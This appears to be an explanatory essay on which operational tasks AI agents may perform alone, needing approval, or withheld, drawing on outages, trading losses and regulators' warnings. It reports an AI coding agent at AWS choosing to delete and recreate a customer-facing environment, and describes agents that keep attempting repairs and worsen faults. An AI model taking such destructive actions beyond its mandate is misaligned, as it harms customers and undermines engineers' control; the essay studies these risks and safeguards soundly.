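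An agent's diagnosis still needs checking. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates AI as superhuman at reading logs but says it still confuses correlation with causation. If errors begin just after a new release, an agent may blame the release when the cause is a surge of traffic. Some diagnoses are easy to test. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer asks why about 44 software tests have stopped running, and Claude finds that they disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning. Switching the feature off would show whether that was the cause.

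### Should agents make the repairs?

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, software engineer Boris Tane (2026) argues that agents should become the first responders. He says companies ignore weak warning signs because waking an engineer is expensive. Agents could investigate thousands of these signs, such as a gradual 3 per cent rise in response time, and call a person only for something new. An agent that finds a cause would usually write the fix and submit it as a pull request, a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects. This is mostly "allow with approval" in the decision table. Tane sells a product for this kind of work, so he has an interest in the argument.

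His proposed trial is sensible and requires few resources. A team gives an agent read access, has it investigate the noisiest alarm for two weeks, and counts how often the engineers reached a conclusion the agent had missed. The team should also count how often the agent reports a wrong cause.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a reply published on Surfing Complexity, the reliability specialist Lorin Hochstein accepts that agents will repair many faults but worries about the rare one they can't. Tane expects the agent to call a person at that point, but Hochstein fears that it will keep trying and make the fault worse. People would then arrive late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent had changed, perhaps while the agent was still issuing commands.

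Each attempted repair can make the staff's job harder. If they don't know which repairs took effect, three attempts leave 2³ = 8 possible combinations to sort out, and ten leave 1,024.

The disagreement is largely about whether an agent will give up when it should. In the Princeton tests, agents' confidence was a poor guide to their success, which supports Hochstein's view. The problem could arise with Google's AI Operator, which repairs minor incidents alone but needs human approval for critical operations. If the alarm continues after a repair, the agent investigates again and devises another repair, which is the loop Hochstein fears. As precautions, Google has the agent hand over its full history when it can't find the cause, and gives engineers a "red button" that pauses the actions of all agents at once.

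A fixed rule would be safer than relying on the agent's judgement. After one failed repair, the system could withdraw the agent's permission to make changes and send an engineer a list of the changes the agent had already made. This would sometimes wake an engineer for a fault that a second attempt would have fixed, but that is minor compared with the incident Hochstein describes.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues think artificially preserving manual repair skills is counterproductive, and want engineers to design safe limits for agents instead. Bainbridge's warning that unused skills fade is a strong objection. A team could address it by having people handle some ordinary incidents without the agent.

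### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Conventional automation can also make a fault worse, as it did during a long outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS. The outage began late on 19 October 2025 in the Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database that many other services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB's address through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses.

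AWS had divided the work of updating these addresses between two kinds of program. A planner regularly wrote new lists of addresses, and three copies of another program, the enactor, installed them. The copies worked independently so that one could fail without stopping the updates. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how they interacted:

1. One enactor checked that its list was newer than the installed one, but then ran into unusually long delays.
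2. The planner meanwhile produced many newer lists, and another enactor installed one of them.
3. The delayed enactor, still relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new list with its old one.
4. The other enactor then cleaned up outdated lists and deleted the one that was now in use.

DynamoDB's address record for the region was now empty, so programs that looked it up could not connect. The deletion also prevented any enactor from installing another list, and people had to repair the system by hand.

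SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), by the Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro, attributes the outage to two systems that each worked correctly. That is a little generous, because AWS calls the cause a latent defect. But the outage fits Perrow's idea of a system accident quite well, since neither the delay nor the clean-up would have done much harm alone. The spare copies, which AWS had added for resilience, allowed the two to interact.

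Engineers found the source after 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption continued until 2:20 p.m. The software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many that its attempts timed out, and it queued them again. The engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they slowed the incoming work and began restarting parts of the system.

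Another backlog then delayed the network settings for new servers. Automatic health checks ran before the settings arrived, wrongly marked healthy equipment as faulty, and took it out of service. Engineers stopped some of these removals at 9:36 a.m. by switching off an automatic response.

Much of the repair therefore consisted of slowing automation or turning it off. An agent that launched more servers to restore capacity would probably have lengthened the queues. AWS later switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the defect. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer, which shares traffic between servers, may remove when health checks fail.

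Faster diagnosis would have helped, but perhaps not much. If an agent had found the source in 14 minutes instead of 50 and everything else had taken the same time, it would have saved 36 of the 872 minutes, or about 4 per cent. The saving might have been larger, because servers lost contact gradually, so an earlier repair would have left fewer to reconnect.

Human approval can go out of date in the same way as the enactor's check. An engineer might approve a change at 2:00, but someone else may have altered the same record by the time the agent makes the change at 2:10. LegalZoom, an American legal services company, has a system that rereads the record just before applying an approved change and rejects the change if the record no longer matches what the agent expected. In the stricter version, the person who proposed a change also cannot approve it.

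### An outage after an AI agent's change

In December 2025 AWS had a much smaller outage in which an AI agent made the change. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard, engineers let the Kiro coding tool change a system that customers used. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

Amazon acknowledges the interruption but disputes the blame. It says a person had misconfigured the access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption was limited to one region and one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. No customer contacted Amazon about it.

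The company calls the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS "entirely false". But The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* quotes the company as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the incident affected only the company's internal systems.

Amazon is right that the permissions made the deletion possible. Its comparison with other tools is weaker, because an ordinary script deletes an environment only if someone has written that command into it, whereas an agent can choose to delete one to solve some other problem. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This is sensible whether the agent or the engineer was at fault, and it would also help prevent deletions like the one at PocketOS.

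### Verdicts on cloud and network tasks

The decision table gives these verdicts for a typical large service:

| Task | Worst credible outcome | Can people undo it in time? | Interactions | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restarting one of many servers | Minor | Yes | Linear | Outright, after trials |
| Rolling back a release | Serious | Yes, if the old version still works with current data | Complex | Approval |
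| Changing a DNS record used across a region | Serious | No | Complex | Withhold |
| Changing routing between data centres | Serious | No | Complex | Withhold |
| Deleting data or backups | Serious | No | Linear | Withhold |
| Rotating master keys | Serious | No, once the old key is gone | Complex | Withhold |
| Patching a whole estate at once | Serious | No | Complex | Withhold |
| Patching an estate in stages | Serious | Yes, between stages | Complex | Approval |

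**Restarting a server** is safe only while the other servers can handle its work. Google similarly notes that diverting traffic away from a group of servers may be low-risk normally but high-risk when the region is at its busiest. A fixed limit on how many servers can be out of service at once would address this. The bigger problem is that restarts can hide a fault, as a reader of Hochstein's post observes. If a server runs out of memory every night and is restarted, it will seem fine by morning, so the system should alert an engineer after a few restarts of the same server. A simple script can do all of this, so the company may not need an agent.

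**Rolling back a release** used to be the standard cautious repair. It is becoming riskier because AI has increased the number of changes, so going back to last night's version may also remove dozens of other changes, including security fixes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues prefer switching off just the faulty feature or writing a small correction. If an agent proposes a rollback, it should list every change that would be removed so that the approver can check for anything important.

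**Changing DNS or routing** can affect every server in a region, and undoing the change may not help immediately. Computers keep copies of DNS records for a while, so some AWS customers had to wait up to 15 minutes after engineers restored the addresses. A routing mistake can also cut off the people who need to repair it, as Facebook's engineers described after their October 2021 outage. A command issued during routine maintenance disconnected the company's data centres from one another, and a bug stopped the auditing tool from blocking it. The failure also disabled the engineers' usual repair tools, so some had to travel to the data centres.

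Deleting data can be undone if the system hides the data for a few days before erasing it, as Railway does for 48 hours. This moves the task from "withhold" to "allow with approval", as long as someone reviews the pending deletions before the delay ends. The delay is useless if the agent can also delete the hidden copy.

**Rotating a master key** means replacing the secret that encrypts a company's data or the keys to it. The operator should rate creating the new key and destroying the old one separately. An agent could create the new key with approval, because the old one still works if something goes wrong. But destroying the old key makes any backup that still depends on it permanently unreadable, and staff might not find out until they need that backup, perhaps a year later.

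**Patching** every computer at once can leave no healthy ones to fall back on if the patch is faulty. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. Forlini reported that rushed patches may have contributed to some of the outages of November 2026.

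### Payments and trading

*Agentic Payments* (2026), an article by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, describes agents that act within a mandate, choosing when and how to pay and releasing payments without asking a person each time. These agents could cut costs and speed up payments, but their decisions are not always predictable or reproducible, and it may be unclear who is liable for a mistake. So far they have only a small share of the market.

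| Task | Worst credible outcome | Can people undo it in time? | Interactions | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making small purchases within a fixed budget | Minor | Sometimes | Linear | Outright, after trials |
| Planning and bundling a bank's payments | Serious | Yes, before release | Complex | Approval |
| Releasing large payments for settlement | Serious | No | Linear | Withhold |
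| Releasing market orders without fixed limits | Serious | No | Complex | Withhold |
| Releasing market orders within fixed loss limits | Minor | No | Complex | Outright, after trials |
| Halting or reopening a whole market | Serious | No | Complex | Withhold |

The 2012 loss at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, shows why order release needs fixed limits. On 1 August, the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight had put new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician had missed the eighth. That server still held an old, unused program, and the new software reused a setting that switched the old program on. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system sent more than 4 million orders into the market.

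Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. An agent reading those emails might well have prevented the loss, even without permission to trade.

Knight's staff then made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which let the old program run on those as well. A reader of Hochstein's post cites Knight as an example of this kind of harmful repair. People made this mistake without AI, so withholding repairs from agents does not remove the danger. But the mistake was a rollback, which is a good reason to require approval even for repairs that seem cautious.

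The SEC found that Knight lacked a control comparing the orders leaving its router with those coming in. Such a control would have stopped most of the 4 million orders, regardless of what had produced them. It is a short rule that engineers can test, and an agent should not have permission to change it.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows that sensible limits on one trader may not protect the market. US regulators traced much of it to an investment fund's automatic program, which began selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion in an already nervous market. The program followed the rule

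*contracts to sell = 9% of the previous minute's trading volume*

without regard to price or time. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. At 10,000 contracts a minute the rule allowed 900 sales, but at 30,000 it allowed 2,700, even if no new buyers had arrived. The program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

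A five-second halt in futures trading helped stop the fall in prices, which soon began to recover. The exchange's software triggered the halt automatically under a fixed rule. No person could have approved it that quickly, and an agent would have had no obvious advantage over the rule.

Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 share trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier values. Other investors were left with their losses, so a firm should not rate an order as reversible on the assumption that an exchange will cancel it. US authorities later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he intended to cancel, so the fund's program was probably not the only cause.

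Settling large payments is simpler but just as final, because the sending bank cannot take the money back without the recipient's agreement or a court's help. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent almost $900 million. The payment had passed a procedure that required three people. Some lenders kept about $500 million, and an appeals court ruled in Citibank's favour only in September 2022.

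Citibank's mistake shows that approval can achieve little when all the approvers misunderstand the same screen. An agent could help in such a case by comparing the payment amount with the loan agreement and warning that the principal is not yet due. It would need access to the documents, but not to the payment system.

### What central banks and regulators advise

Financial authorities have paid particular attention to the risks of many agents acting at once. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that agents responding to similar information or interacting across institutions could make markets more volatile and strain liquidity, the ready supply of cash and buyers. The Bundesbank also warns of herding among similar agents.

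In June the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, called on institutions to build safeguards against AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). Popowicz's *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wants an AI kill switch before regulation arrives.

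A kill switch would have helped at Knight if someone had used it within the first minute, but it is less clearly useful for a whole market. During the flash crash, many automated trading systems paused as a safeguard, and some shares briefly lost almost all their buyers. If one fault made every bank switch off its agents at once, a similar shortage of buyers could follow. A firm should test what happens to its open trades when it stops its agent, and an exchange should test what happens when many firms stop their agents together.

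### When safeguards can change a verdict

Staged rollout loosens the coupling of a task if

*wait between stages > time to notice + time to diagnose + time to stop the rollout.*

The stages also have to be large enough to reveal the fault. Suppose a patch crashes 1 in 500 of an organisation's 10,000 computers. A first stage of 100 computers has only an 18 per cent chance of showing at least one crash, while a stage of 1,500 has about a 95 per cent chance. Waiting leaves the unpatched computers open to attack, and staging does little against a defect that takes months to appear.

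Backups can make a deletion reversible, but only if staff have recently restored one and the agent's credentials don't give it access to the backups. The restoration also has to finish before serious harm begins, which allows a day for an archive of old invoices but less for a hospital's medication records. Backups cannot reverse a password leak or a settled payment.

Rate limits work best when each command can do only a little harm. For an agent that makes small purchases,

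*largest loss = payments per hour × limit per payment × hours until someone checks.*

If an agent can make 20 payments an hour of up to £50 each, and its payments are checked once a day, the most it can lose between checks is 20 × £50 × 24 = £24,000. A company that can't afford this can lower either limit or check more often. Rate limits give almost no protection against commands that can do serious damage when run once, such as deleting a database or releasing a $900 million payment.

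Owners' limits on their agents also don't restrain the combined effect of many agents with different owners. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports a warning by Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, that agents may move deposits faster than banks can respond. If 200,000 customers' agents each moved £5,000 out of the same bank in an hour, the bank would lose £1 billion in deposits, even though every agent had stayed within its owner's limit. The bank could slow withdrawals, but customers who noticed might take that as a reason to get their money out.
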